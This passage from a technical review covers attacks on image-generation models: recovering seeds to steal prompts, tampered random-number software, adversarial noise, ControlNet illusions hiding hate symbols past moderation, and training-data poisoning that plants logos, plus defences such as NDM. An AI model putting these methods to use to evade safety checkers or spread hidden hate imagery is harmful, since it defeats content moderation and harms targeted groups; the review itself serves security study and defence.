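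Shi and colleagues draw more cautious conclusions than those in the March study of TINA. The signal comes from the original model and could produce the concept even when the prompt did not ask for it. The erased model's image might therefore come from a suppressed memory or from the signal itself. They conclude that how much information remains after erasure is still unresolved.

### What would count as real removal

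To tell whether a concept has been erased from a model, we need to compare the model with one that never learned the concept but is otherwise as similar as possible, with the same architecture and the same training pictures minus those of the concept. The concept would count as removed if it were no easier to recover from the erased model than from the comparison model. A list of failed attacks can't prove removal, since the next attack may succeed, and finding one noise that produces the concept can't prove that it survived.

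Training such a model at the scale of Stable Diffusion is expensive, but smaller models would be enough for a first test. The closest existing control is IVO's failure on F-Lite, which was trained on filtered pictures. F-Lite differs from the erased models in many other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

Fine-tuning can also revive erased concepts, but a capable model can learn a new object from a few pictures, so quick relearning alone is weak evidence that the erased model kept the concept. A comparison with a model that never learned the concept would help here too. If the erased model relearned churches from 20 pictures and the model never trained on them needed 500, the difference would be hard to explain unless the erased model had kept some knowledge of churches.

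The control would also set a reasonable limit on what erasure should achieve. With a detailed enough description, even a model that has never seen a church could draw something that a classifier labels as a church. Making an erased model worse at drawing churches than such a model would also damage its ability to draw other buildings. According to *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026), current methods already have a tradeoff between leaks through related contexts and damage to similar concepts.

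Lu and colleagues point out that the boundaries of a concept are not always clear. Someone who erases Van Gogh's style from a model may or may not want to remove Edvard Munch's, which is related. A developer has to decide this before any test can show whether the erasure worked.

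## Seeds and the random-number generator as a point of attack

Starting noise calculated from a picture can encode nearly the whole picture. Ordinary random noise encodes no picture but still influences the result. An attacker can exploit this influence by working out a picture's seed or by controlling the software that supplies the noise. What the attacker gains depends on how much of the image is determined by the noise rather than the prompt.

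### What a seed controls

*Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) reports the largest test so far. It combined 1,024 seeds with 22,512 prompts on two models, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the one-step model SDXL Turbo, generating about 46 million pictures. A classifier trained on 9,000 pictures per seed identified the seed of a new picture more than 99.9% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing.

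Some seeds tended to produce grey pictures whatever the prompt, and others added a border or a bright strip of sky. With the seed fixed, the position of a horse stayed much the same when the adjective in the prompt changed, as did the size and depth of a bowl. Image quality also varied by seed. The best seed for Stable Diffusion 2.0 had an FID of 21.60 and the worst 31.97, and the seeds ranked similarly on a second set of prompts.

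*Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* also switched seeds partway through generation, saw no visible change, and took this as a sign that only the starting noise matters. However, the test used DDIM, which normally adds no noise after the start, so the new seed probably had no noise to change.

Seeds can also affect whether a picture matches its prompt. In *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024), one seed gave 14 correct pictures out of 16 for prompts that describe an arrangement of objects, while another gave 3. With the second seed, objects were often squeezed into very small areas or missing. These two seeds are illustrations, so the typical difference between seeds is probably smaller.

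### Why the layout follows the noise

In *Colorful-Noise*, Cohen, Abramovich and Shamir (2026) split each of ten SDXL noises into low, middle and high frequency bands, then recombined the bands in all 1,000 possible ways. Low frequencies are slow changes across the whole array, and high frequencies are changes from one number to the next. With the prompt fixed, pictures that shared the low band had similar structure and colours. The middle band changed details, and the high band had very little effect.

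They also replaced the low band of the noise with a scaled-down version of the low band of a photograph. Even with an empty prompt, the model then produced pictures with roughly the photograph's colours and shapes. Replacing the other bands did not have this effect.

Part of the reason lies in how developers train these models. Everaert, Fitsios and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting the Signal-Leak Bias in Diffusion Models*, pointed out that even the noisiest training examples still contain a little of the original picture. For Stable Diffusion, the last step is

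$$z_T = 0.068\,z_0 + 0.998\,\epsilon .$$

In each number, the noise is about 15 times as strong as the trace of the picture, but it mostly cancels out when many numbers are averaged. One layer of the latent has 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers, so the average of its noise has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. If the layer's average in the clean picture is 1, the trace adds 0.068, more than four standard deviations. In a patch of 16 × 16 numbers with the same average, the trace is only about as large as the standard deviation of the averaged noise. The network can therefore learn to estimate the brightness and colour of large areas from a latent that is almost all noise, but not the fine detail.

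When the model generates a picture, it starts from noise that contains no trace of a picture, but the network treats chance differences between areas of the noise as if they came from one. Slightly high average values in one corner, for example, affect what the network draws there. Over a whole layer, random noise averages close to zero, which the network interprets as medium brightness. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed* that this stops Stable Diffusion from making very dark or very bright pictures. They proposed training with a schedule that ends in pure noise.

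The trace is probably only part of the explanation, because Cohen and colleagues could also control colour and layout through the noise in Flux, a newer type of model, although this took more tuning. Pictures have most of their strength in the low frequencies, while random noise is equally strong at all frequencies. Large shapes are therefore easier to recognise than details at every noise level, and a model tends to settle them first.

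### A blank picture from a shifted mean

*Step Vulnerability Guided Mean Fluctuation Adversarial Attack against Conditional Diffusion Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2024) reports an extreme case in which shifting the mean of the starting noise by 10% made the model produce a blank image without texture. The mean is normally zero, so the 10% presumably refers to the standard deviation, which would mean adding 0.1 to every number in the noise.

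Such a small change could matter because the DDIM formula for the clean latent divides by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, which is about 0.068 at the first step. If the network's noise prediction stayed the same, a shift of 0.1 in the noise would move every number in the estimated clean latent by 0.1 / 0.068 ≈ 1.5. These numbers usually vary by about 1, so the whole picture would move towards one extreme.

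Researchers have checked the length of inverted noise latents, but such a check could easily miss this shift. In Stable Diffusion, the shift would add about 16,384 × 0.1² = 164 to the squared length, less than the normal standard deviation of 181. A check on the mean would catch it, because a mean of 0.1 is almost 13 standard deviations from the expected value.

An attack that produces a blank picture is sabotage rather than a safety failure. The Mean Fluctuation Attack, which Yu and colleagues built on this observation, makes faint changes to a picture supplied by the user, such as one with a gap for the model to fill. These changes shift the mean of the network's noise predictions, while the starting noise stays the same. When the gaps were large, the attack raised FID from 10.6 to 52.5, compared with 18.4 for an earlier attack. People might also use such attacks to protect their own photographs,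 since the changes could spoil other people's attempts to edit them.

### Searching for noise that fails

Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-Guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*, searched for such failures automatically. Their method, SAGE, looks for prompts and latents that make a model leave out or distort the requested object. In the latent search, it starts with random noise $z$ and adds a change $d$, which it adjusts repeatedly:

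$$d \leftarrow d + r\,\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_d L(z+d)\big).$$

The score $L$ rises as a group of image classifiers becomes less confident that the picture shows the object. The step size is $\alpha$, and $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that helps the search avoid getting stuck.

This resembles the sign method for attacking classifiers, but the gradient fades as it passes through all the denoising steps. SAGE therefore mixes a little of $d$ into a later latent during the search to give the gradient a shorter path, and removes this shortcut before making the final picture. To reduce the risk that the search succeeds by fooling the classifiers instead of the generator, Liu and colleagues added a classifier trained only on the outlines of objects. In a small test, the share of real failures rose from 32.5% to 77.5%.

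On Stable Diffusion 2.1, human judges confirmed a failure in 80.7% of SAGE's searches, compared with 12.5% for a standard gradient attack. Of the latents SAGE found, 12.7% were statistical outliers, compared with 75.0% for the standard attack. The outlier test measured the mean, variance and shape of the distribution but, like the tests of length, did not measure how the numbers were arranged.

Some of these latents gave natural-looking pictures of a suitable background without the object, and others gave distorted pictures. Liu and colleagues found a connected region around each distorting latent they examined, in which every sample gave a similar distortion even when they changed the prompt. They support the claim that the distortion does not depend on the prompt with a set of examples, so it is unclear how far this holds.

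They argue that ordinary sampling can reach these regions because their probability is not zero. That is a weak argument in a space with so many dimensions. If a region contained 90% of the probability for each of 16,384 independent numbers, a random draw would land in it about once in 10⁷⁵⁰ attempts. Better evidence is that they also saw distorted pictures with ordinary random noise. For five kinds of object that SAGE had identified as fragile, random noise produced pictures without the object 2.7% of the time on Stable Diffusion 2.1, 9.2% on version 1.5 and 50.5% on the older model GLIDE.

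### Working out the seed from a picture

In *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (2025), Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues recovered seeds as a first step in reconstructing secret prompts. Such prompts can be worth money. By one estimate, the 50 most successful sellers on the prompt marketplace PromptBase earned about $187,000 in nine months of 2022.

Their tool, SeedSnitch, uses the model's encoder to turn the picture back into a latent $z_0$. For each possible seed $s$, it generates the noise $\epsilon_s$ and picks the seed with the smallest average squared difference:

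$$\hat s=\arg\min_s\;\frac{1}{n}\,\|z_0-\epsilon_s\|_2^2 .$$

This works because a finished latent still slightly resembles its starting noise. SeedSnitch doesn't have to generate any pictures, so it can test many seeds quickly. The attacker needs to know which model made the picture and how the software turned the seed into noise.

With arrays this large, even a weak correlation is enough to identify the right seed. The correlation between two unrelated arrays of 16,384 random numbers has a standard deviation of 1/128, or about 0.008. The best of 100,000 wrong seeds would typically reach about 0.033 by chance, and the best of four billion only about 0.049. Searching a larger range of seeds therefore takes the attacker longer but hardly reduces accuracy.

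Mächtle and colleagues found two weaknesses. The reference software for Stable Diffusion 3.5 chose its seeds from 100,000 possible values. Several other popular programs, in at least some configurations, generated the noise on the CPU with PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. PyTorch's CPU generator uses only the last 32 bits of a seed, so seeds that differ by a multiple of 2³² give the same noise, and there are about 4.3 billion (2³²) different noise patterns.

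| Pictures | Seeds searched | Correct seed found | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 test pictures | 100,000 | 100% | About 85 seconds |
| 895 pictures from the website CivitAI | The true seed and 100,000 others | 95% | Not stated |
| 50 pictures from CivitAI | About 4.3 billion | 100% | About 140 minutes |

The last result is better than a random selection would have given, because Mächtle and colleagues chose 50 pictures they already knew came from the weak generator. In the larger CivitAI set, 95% of the seeds were effectively within the 32-bit range. Mächtle and colleagues suspect that most of the pictures on which the method failed had been edited later or came from a different generator. The pictures in these tests had their seeds and prompts openly attached, so an attacker would need SeedSnitch only when the creator had removed this information.

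Knowing the seed helps an attacker who is testing possible prompts, because with the wrong seed, the differences between images come mostly from the seed. When Mächtle and colleagues changed one style term in a prompt but kept the seed, the median difference between the latents was about 0.25, compared with about 1 when they kept the prompt and changed the seed.

Their second tool, PromptPirate, tries combinations of style terms with the recovered seed and keeps improving the best ones. When the picture's subject was given, the pictures from its reconstructed prompts had an average perceptual similarity of 0.52 to the original pictures, compared with 0.47 for the best earlier method. When the subject also had to be inferred, the scores were 0.40 and 0.37. The earlier method recovered the wording better, with a text similarity of 0.77 against 0.71 when the subject was given.

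When Mächtle and colleagues tested PromptPirate with a wrong seed, its scores fell by about 5% on average. This suggests that the correct seed matters less than they imply by calling it essential. If the perceptual score fell by that proportion, it would be about 0.49, still above the earlier method's 0.47. The search procedure may therefore account for more of the improvement than the seed does.

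A larger seed range would stop SeedSnitch. At the speed of the 140-minute search, trying every 64-bit seed would take more than a million years. Mächtle and colleagues recommend a cryptographic generator with a 256-bit seed. Drawing the noise would take about eight times as long, but this step takes at most 0.037% of total generation time, so users would hardly notice. The change cannot protect pictures already public. Hugging Face, which maintains one of the affected programs, acknowledged the report but planned no immediate change.

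### When tampered software supplies the noise

Recovering a seed reveals information about a picture that already exists. *DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who wants to control future pictures by getting tampered software onto the victim's computer. The software supplies noise chosen by the attacker, without changing the model's weights or the user's prompt.

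*DiffusionHijack* states that no previous research had examined the security of the random-number generator in a diffusion model. Its attack may be the first of its kind on image generators, but the general idea is older. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) tampered with the generator behind randomised smoothing, a method that uses random noise to certify that a classifier is robust. One version of that attack changed a single bit in every 64. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026), published three months before *DiffusionHijack*, described seeds, software libraries and machine-learning frameworks as possible targets for tampering.

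The main result in *DiffusionHijack* is an SSIM of 1.00 between pictures. SSIM compares the structure of two pictures and equals 1 when they are identical. The table gives the paper's results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 at a guidance scale of 7.5.

| Noise | Prompt | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's | Known to the attacker | 1.000 |
| Ordinary random noise | The same prompt each time | 0.179 |
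| The attacker's | Unknown to the attacker | 0.222 |
| From the quantum generator | Unknown to the attacker | 0.109 |

The similarity of 1.00 is expected because DDIM produces the same image whenever the noise and the prompt are the same. It also stayed at 1.00 when the sampler added noise at later steps, because the attacker's seed fixed that noise too. The result confirms that the tampered software supplied the intended noise, but it does not measure how much control the attacker has over the image when they do not know the prompt.

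With an unknown prompt, the similarity was 0.222, about twice the comparison value of 0.109, so the attacker's noise had an effect. But this is only slightly higher than the 0.179 for ordinary pictures that share just a prompt. The noise probably carried over some layout and colour, while the prompt still determined most of the content. The effect was stronger at a guidance scale of 1.0, where the model followed the prompt less closely. The similarity there was 0.279, compared with 0.066 for fresh noise. These results do not support the abstract's claim that the attack works independently of the user's prompt, and the paper's limitations section describes the similarity as "moderate rather than perfect".

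You and colleagues also report that 98% to 100% of the pictures from attacks with an unsafe target passed Stable Diffusion's safety checker. They did not separately assess whether those pictures were unsafe, and a harmless picture would also pass. An attacker can also choose noise already known to produce a picture that passes, in which case a high rate mainly reflects that selection and the checker's existing gaps.

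The paper reports a "cosine distance" of 2.2 to 2.6 between the prompt and the picture in CLIP's space as evidence that the pictures departed from what the user wanted. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and since a cosine is never below −1, the distance cannot exceed 2. The figures are therefore wrong or measure something else, and they cannot support the claim.

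The attack is also easier to detect than the paper suggests. Checking the model's weights would not reveal it, but a user who ran the same prompt twice would get the same picture both times. In the paper's example, three runs produced three identical cats on a windowsill. Comparing the installed software with the official release could also reveal the change. An attacker who can alter the software that generates the noise may well be able to alter the software that checks or saves the picture, which would give them more control.

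A more serious version of the attack would use noise optimised to produce forbidden content, like the noise used against models that have had concepts erased. You et al. did not test how often such noise would work with an unsuspecting user's prompts.

### What the quantum generator adds

As a defence, You and colleagues take the noise from a quantum random-number generator, which produces numbers from unpredictable physical events. This reduced the similarity between pictures to 0.183 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, practically the same as with ordinary random noise. They also prove that the chance of the quantum noise exactly matching the attacker's noise is effectively zero.

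The proof is correct but has little to do with quantum physics, since a fresh draw from any good generator would also practically never match. The defence works because it passes the noise to the model from outside the tampered function, so the model never uses the attacker's noise. An operating system can supply fresh noise in the same way. According to Prabhu and colleagues, Unix-like systems collect unpredictable events, such as the timing of key presses, and use them to seed a secure generator. Such sources would also stop both versions of the attack by You and colleagues, who acknowledge this but consider quantum hardware more secure.

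For their experiment, the researchers generated 50 million quantum random numbers in advance and loaded them from storage. That is enough for about 3,000 pictures at Stable Diffusion's usual size, after which the software needs new numbers or has to repeat old ones. An attacker who can read the stored file can predict the noise, however unpredictable the numbers were when the device produced them.

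Prabhu and colleagues propose a more general defence, RNGGuard, which finds where a program requests random numbers and replaces insecure calls with trusted ones. It can also run statistical tests while the program runs, but this slows the program considerably. Testing one array at a time would not be enough against DiffusionHijack, because an array from a normal random draw looks random however often the software reuses it. Comparing successive arrays would reveal the repetition.

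### Using the noise to detect unsafe requests

Defenders can also use noise. *NDM* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the network's first noise prediction to detect sexual content before the image is generated. At the first step, the latent is random regardless of the prompt, so any consistent difference between the predictions for safe and unsafe requests must come from the prompt. NDM is therefore a kind of prompt filter that relies on how the generator itself interprets the text. It raises the guidance scale to 12.5 for this step to make the prompt's influence easier to detect. It then reduces the prediction to a single number and applies a simple classifier.

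The classifier detected 95.1% of sexual prompts on average and took about 0.95 seconds per prompt. Stable Diffusion's safety checker caught 57.4% and took about 12 seconds, mostly because it can't run until the picture is finished.

The 93.8% detection rate on the I2P test set may be too high. Sun and colleagues trained the classifier on 500 sexual prompts from I2P and tested it on 931, so the two sets may share many prompts. The safe training examples were captions of everyday photographs, so the classifier may also have learned differences in style. It did equally well on prompts from two attacks absent from its training data, which is better evidence that it recognises sexual content. However, only 60.7% of the I2P prompts had produced nudity on the unprotected model, so at least 33% of the prompts were flagged without having produced nudity in that test.

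A service can refuse the flagged prompts or let NDM produce a safer picture. For the second option, a language model writes a list of things to avoid in the particular picture. The sampler uses this "negative prompt" in place of the empty one:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_{\text{neg}}+s\,(\epsilon_{\text{cond}}-\epsilon_{\text{neg}}).$$

In the earlier guidance example, the prediction with the prompt was 0.5 and the guided result was 2.45. If the prediction with the negative prompt is 0.6, the result becomes 0.6 + 7.5 × (0.5 − 0.6) = −0.15, so the sampler moves away from the unwanted content.

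NDM also adjusts the starting noise. For each meaningful word, it sums the word's attention over the region where that attention is strongest. It then changes the noise to reduce the largest sum, usually to 70% of its original value. This assumes that the dominant word in an unsafe request is often the sexual one.

The table shows how often NudeNet found nudity in pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4. In the refusal column, every prompt that the classifier missed counts as a success for the attacker.

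| Prompts | No defence | NDM, safer picture | NDM, refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 60.7% | 9.8% | 6.2% |
| SneakyPrompt, real words | 76.0% | 10.0% | 4.5% |
| SneakyPrompt, invented words | 73.5% | 11.0% | 6.5% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 78.5% | 6.3% | 5.1% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 90.9% | 31.7% | 4.0% |

The classifier missed only 4.0% of the MMA-Diffusion prompts, but 31.7% still led to nudity when NDM was used to make the picture safe. In most of these cases, NDM had detected the request but failed to remove the content, so refusal would be safer for prompts of this kind. Sun and colleagues also used a stronger noise adjustment for this set than for the others and reported the best of three trials, so an operator who does not know which attack to expect might get worse results.

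Adjusting the noise contributed about as much as the negative prompt. On I2P, the success rate fell from 60.7% to 31.2% with the noise adjustment alone, to 28.8% with the tailored negative prompt alone, and to 9.7% with both. Harmless pictures hardly changed, with an FID of 0.3 against the original model's pictures, compared with 62.7 for ESD. NDM has an advantage on this measure because it changes a picture only if the classifier flags the prompt.

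NDM is part of the sampling code, so only hosted services can rely on it. Sun and colleagues tested it with random starting noise, not against an attacker who also chooses the noise.

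## Hate symbols hidden in AI-generated illusions

The starting noise influences a picture's layout and colours, but it is hard to use it to put a particular symbol into a picture. It is much easier to give the model an image of the symbol as a second input. The model then draws the scene that the prompt describes and arranges its light and dark areas to match the symbol. This produces a hidden-pattern illusion, in which a viewer sees the scene up close and the symbol from a distance or in a thumbnail.

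### From QR codes to hidden words

The method grew out of attempts to make QR codes attractive. By July 2023, the makers of the website QRBTF had used Stable Diffusion to turn the codes into illustrations. Fu, 赛博迪克朗 and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Diffusion QR Code 101*, credit them with the idea, which the Reddit user nhciao first showed publicly. Most of the pictures looked like anime or manga art, and according to John, in *These AI-generated QR code designs are pretty incredible*, they still worked as codes. A scanner mainly needs to tell the dark squares from the light ones, so the drawing inside each square can vary a good deal.

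The illustrations relied on ControlNet, an added network that makes a diffusion model follow the shapes in a supplied picture, the control image. Apolinário Passos, a researcher at Hugging Face, told Motherboard that a user then created optical illusions by putting other black-and-white patterns into a ControlNet meant for QR codes. Know Your Meme's *Spiral Town / AI Spiral Art* dates the first famous example, a village whose buildings and shadows form a spiral, to 10 September 2023. A checkerboard village followed, and Thubron's *Trippy AI-generated geometric villages attract plenty of praise* reports that a post of it on X drew almost 7 million views. Later that month, people were sharing a picture of seven people in evening dress on a brightly lit street, in which the word "OBEY" appeared when viewers squinted.

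Some users of X worried that companies would use such pictures to influence people without their knowledge. Whiddington, in *A New A.I.-Generation Technique Can Create Hypnotic Optical Art*, compared this worry to the American panic over subliminal advertising in the 1950s, which later research mostly found to be exaggerated. Passos also thought the alarm was sensationalist. A subliminal message is supposed to work unnoticed, but "OBEY" became popular because so many people noticed it.

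### How extremists took up the method

Extremists started using these illusions at about the same time. *Propaganda for Fun*, by the ADL, an American organisation that monitors antisemitism, describes 4chan threads from around September 2023 in which users shared instructions and made hateful pictures together. Olivier Cauberghs, a researcher at the company Textgain, described the results in *For the Lulz?*, published by the Global Network on Extremism and Technology on 13 November 2023. He reported that some users had begun making antisemitic pictures after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, and had then moved on to hiding the message. He found neo-Nazi symbols, an antisemitic caricature, images of Hitler and racist slogans inside ordinary scenes, where spotting them worked as a kind of inside joke.

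The ADL also found examples on Telegram, Gab, X and TikTok, including an image of a winter cabin that concealed a death's-head symbol used by white supremacists. In April 2024, a white supremacist group rented three roadside billboards near Detroit for Hitler's birthday. One showed an apparently AI-generated mountain range with an image of Hitler in it. The company that took the booking apologised and said the messages had been discreet enough to get past its filters.

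The articles are good evidence that extremists use the method, but neither includes a count of the pictures, so they don't show how common it is. ADL said such pictures were not yet widely used offline. Cauberghs fears that the humour makes extremist ideas more acceptable to young people. This is plausible, but he gives no measurements of the effect.

### How ControlNet steers the denoising

Zhang, Rao and Agrawala developed ControlNet (*Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, 2023) because prompts are a poor way to specify a composition. It lets users show the model what they want with a drawing of a pose or the outlines of a building.

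ControlNet leaves the original denoising network unchanged and adds a trainable copy of its first half, which has 12 blocks, and of its middle block. A small extra network shrinks the control image from 512 × 512 pixels to a 64 × 64 grid, the size of Stable Diffusion's latent, and passes it to the copy. At every denoising step, the outputs of the copy's 13 blocks go into the original network, which combines them with its own values. For a single block, the calculation is

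$$y_c=\mathcal F(x;\Theta)+\mathcal Z\big(\mathcal F(x+\mathcal Z(c;\Theta_{z1});\Theta_c);\Theta_{z2}\big).$$

Here $x$ is the block's input, $c$ is the control signal, $\Theta$ are the original weights and $\Theta_c$ are the copy's weights. The two $\mathcal Z$ terms are "zero convolutions", layers whose weights are all zero when training begins. The copy therefore contributes nothing at first, and the model generates images as well as it did before. The control image's influence grows as training continues.

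Suppose that a block doubles its input, that $x$ is 1, and that the control signal is 1 in light areas and 0 in dark ones. Before training, the output is 2 everywhere. Suppose that after training the first zero convolution multiplies by 0.4 and the second by 0.5, while the copy still doubles its input. The output is then 2 + 0.5 × 2 × (1 + 0.4) = 3.4 in a light area and 2 + 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 3.0 in a dark one. The control image makes a small difference between the two areas at each step. The user can multiply the copy's contribution by a number, here called the control strength, to make the picture follow the control image more or less closely.

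Training uses the same objective as ordinary diffusion training, with a control image for each picture. Zhang, Rao and Agrawala removed the prompt from half of the examples so that the copy would learn to recognise content in the control image. The model learns to follow the control image suddenly. In one run, its pictures did not match the control image for thousands of steps, then began to match it at step 6,133. People also ranked pictures that five methods made from sketches, with 5 as the best score. ControlNet averaged 4.28 for following the sketch, and the best earlier method averaged 3.28.

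A ControlNet also takes fairly little computing power to train. For one task, controlling a scene's depth, a ControlNet trained on a single consumer graphics card produced results competitive with those of an industrial model trained on a large cluster. This helps explain why versions for QR codes appeared within months of the paper. Someone who downloads such a version can make an illusion with just a picture of the pattern and a compatible image model, without computing gradients or running a search.

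### Why the pattern is easier to see from a distance

A ControlNet trained on outlines guides where the model places the edges of objects. One trained on QR codes mainly affects which areas are light and which are dark, and the model can match that pattern in many ways while still following the prompt. A dark patch can be a coat, a doorway or a tree in shadow. In the "OBEY" picture, the clothes of the people in the street form the letters.

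Viewing the image from a distance or shrinking it reveals the pattern because both average neighbouring pixels. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, the letters average 0.4, their surroundings average 0.6, and details of the scene make single pixels vary by about 0.3. Up close, this variation is larger than the 0.2 difference between the letters and their surroundings. Shrinking the picture to an eighth of its width averages blocks of 64 pixels. If the details were independent from pixel to pixel, their variation would fall to 0.3 / 8, or about 0.04, and the 0.2 difference would be about five times as large. Details in real images are not independent from pixel to pixel, so averaging reduces their variation by less.

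Geng, Park and Owens (2024), in *Factorized Diffusion*, showed that a model can draw the coarse and fine parts of a picture from different prompts, with no control image. At every step, their method makes a noise prediction for each of two prompts and combines the low frequencies of one with the high frequencies of the other, so the subject of the finished picture changes with viewing distance. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) notes that a model that settles coarse structure before detail can't rearrange the scene around a small figure it adds late. But this order helps with illusions, because the large light and dark areas are in place early and the later steps turn them into streets and trees.

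### Making 1,860 test images

Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) published the first systematic study of hateful illusions, *Hate in Plain Sight*. They wanted to know how reliably someone could mass-produce such images without hand-picking the best results.

The researchers began with 62 hate messages: 23 words or phrases, mostly slurs, and 39 images covering 18 kinds of symbol, such as the swastika. Most of the candidates came from a language model, and GPT-4o filtered out eight that it did not classify as hateful or sensitive. The researchers also used GPT-4o to generate 30 settings for the scenes, such as a forest or a desert, and took one matching prompt for each from the Lexica gallery. They then combined every message with every scene using Stable Diffusion and ControlNet, which produced 1,860 images.

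Three members of the research team then each judged all the images independently, in two rounds. In the first, they looked at the original image and noted whether they could see a message from the list straight away. Images that failed this test went to a second round, where the annotators looked at blurred and shrunken versions. They decided each case by majority vote.

| Hidden message | Images | Visible at once | Visible only in the second round | Not visible | Share carrying the message |
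|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words and phrases | 690 | 248 | 356 | 86 | 87.5% |
| Symbols | 1,170 | 783 | 184 | 203 | 82.6% |
| Total | 1,860 | 1,031 | 540 | 289 | 84.5% |

The annotators' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.783. Kappa compares the observed agreement $P$ with the agreement $P_e$ that chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{P-P_e}{1-P_e}.$$

If the score covers the three outcomes in the table, two people choosing at random in those proportions would agree on about 42% of the images, and a kappa of 0.783 means that pairs of annotators agreed on about 87%. That kappa is far higher than the 0.24 for hateful pictures in *RISE*, but the task was also easier, because annotators only had to decide whether they could make out a message already known to be hateful, not whether a scene was hateful. They agreed more on words (0.860) than on symbols (0.725), perhaps because half-formed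 symbols are more ambiguous.

The 84.5% is therefore a sound estimate of how often the message survived in the picture, at least for people who know what to look for. It is a weaker guide to what ordinary viewers would notice, because the annotators knew the list of messages and saw each one in 30 scenes. Some of the 1,031 images that they read immediately would probably puzzle a stranger. Even the annotators missed the message at first in 356 of the 604 images with legible words (59%). The share was only 19% for symbols, but Qu and colleagues had used a higher control strength for them, so the difference does not show that words are easier to hide.

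### Legibility against subtlety

Someone hiding a message in an image wants it to be legible but not obvious, and these aims conflict. A weak control signal leaves the message unreadable, even in a thumbnail, while a strong one makes it obvious and the scene starts to look like a stencil. Qu and colleagues measured this on a subset of images that all hid the same message. As they raised the control strength, the share of images with a legible message kept growing. The share in which it was legible but not obvious grew at first and then shrank, because more of the messages were immediately visible.

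The best compromise may differ between messages, since a long phrase has finer strokes than a simple symbol. A person can also reduce the effect of the trade-off by generating a few dozen images and posting the best one. About 29% of all the images in the study were already of the subtle kind.

Qu and colleagues turned off Stable Diffusion's safety checker to collect the 1,860 images. When they turned it back on, it blocked 3.0% of them, or about 56. Its list of blocked concepts has no entry for hate symbols, so it probably blocked most of the 56 by accident. The other automated moderators in the study also missed most of the hateful illusions.

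A ban on control images would also block many harmless uses of the technique. Gao, Yang and Liu (2025), in *PTDiffusion*, mention fashion, advertising, puzzles that train children's observation, and eyesight tests. Researchers have also proposed illusions as CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. *SMSP* (2026) used a ControlNet for QR codes to hide characters in scenes and test whether vision-language models could read them. The same tool draws a spiral or a swastika depending on the control image, so a hosted service could start by checking that image, where the symbol is still clearly visible.

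### Could the starting noise do the same?

The illusions in *Hate in Plain Sight* came from control images, not from an adversarial seed. The symbol would appear with any ordinary random starting noise. Searches of the research literature found no study that hides a chosen symbol through the starting noise alone, though one may exist.

The noise from an ordinary seed is very unlikely to match a hate symbol by chance. Suppose the symbol needs a particular pattern on an 8 × 8 grid, and the noise makes each cell light or dark with equal probability. The chance that one seed produces that pattern is 1 in 2⁶⁴. A generator with 32-bit seeds offers 2³² noise arrays, so the chance that any of them fits is about 1 in 4 billion. If up to six of the 64 cells may be wrong, that chance rises to about 2%, but an attacker would still have to find the right seed.

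Noise designed to hide a symbol is more promising. Cohen and colleagues steered colour and layout by replacing the low frequencies of the noise. They also used rough coloured sketches as templates, which the model turned into scenes with roughly the same colours in the same places. They did not try to hide anything, and their control was loose. The model sometimes gave a colour to the wrong object, and masks lost detail when shrunk to the size of the latent. In a test with grids of coloured patches, a ControlNet matched the local colours more closely, with an error of 7.30 against 10.12 for the noise method, but the noise method followed the prompt better, with a CLIP score of 32.68 against 27.95. A likely reason for both results is that the noise acts only once, at the start, while ControlNet repeats its signal at every step. The noise method's looser control might be enough to hide a large,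 simple shape, but probably not a slogan.

DDIM inversion could also turn a finished illusion into a starting noise that roughly reproduces it, but someone who already has the illusion would gain very little.

PTDiffusion comes closer to hiding a picture through the latent, without a ControlNet. Gao and colleagues first invert the picture they want to hide into noise, then reconstruct it from that noise while the model generates the new scene from random noise. A Fourier transform describes each latent as a sum of waves, with a magnitude for each wave's strength and a phase for its position. The phases hold most of the information about shapes. During the early steps, the method copies phases from the reconstruction into the new scene and leaves the magnitudes unchanged. In the later steps, the model finishes the image without this copying. The method changes the latent repeatedly during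 denoising, so it does more than choose the starting noise.

*Diffusion Illusions* (2023) hides a chosen image, such as a QR code, by optimising pictures directly against a target. Some of its illusions are sets of pictures that reveal another picture when stacked.

### When the training data adds the symbol

The maker of a hidden-pattern illusion chooses to include the symbol, but a model can also be made to add a logo that its user never requested. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) studied this attack in *Silent Branding Attack*. The attacker edits a logo into pictures, leaves the captions unchanged, and publishes the collection as free training data, without needing access to the model, the prompt or the noise. A model fine-tuned on the collection then adds the logo to backpacks, mugs or walls in the images it generates.

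The attack exploits how models learn repeated details. In a first experiment, Jang and colleagues fine-tuned SDXL on pictures that all contained the same toy, with captions that never mentioned it. The toy then appeared in every picture the model generated, even for a prompt about a campfire. For the attack, an automated procedure finds a place where a logo would look natural and blends the logo into the picture's style. Human reviewers who saw 25 altered pictures mixed with 25 originals rejected few of the altered ones.

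The table shows how often a detector found the logo in pictures from the fine-tuned models, averaged over eight invented logos. The prompts contained no trigger word.

| Share of training pictures with the logo | Trained on Midjourney pictures | Trained on tarot cards |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.5% | 14.3% |
| 50% | 25.6% | 21.3% |
| 100% | 45.0% | 39.7% |

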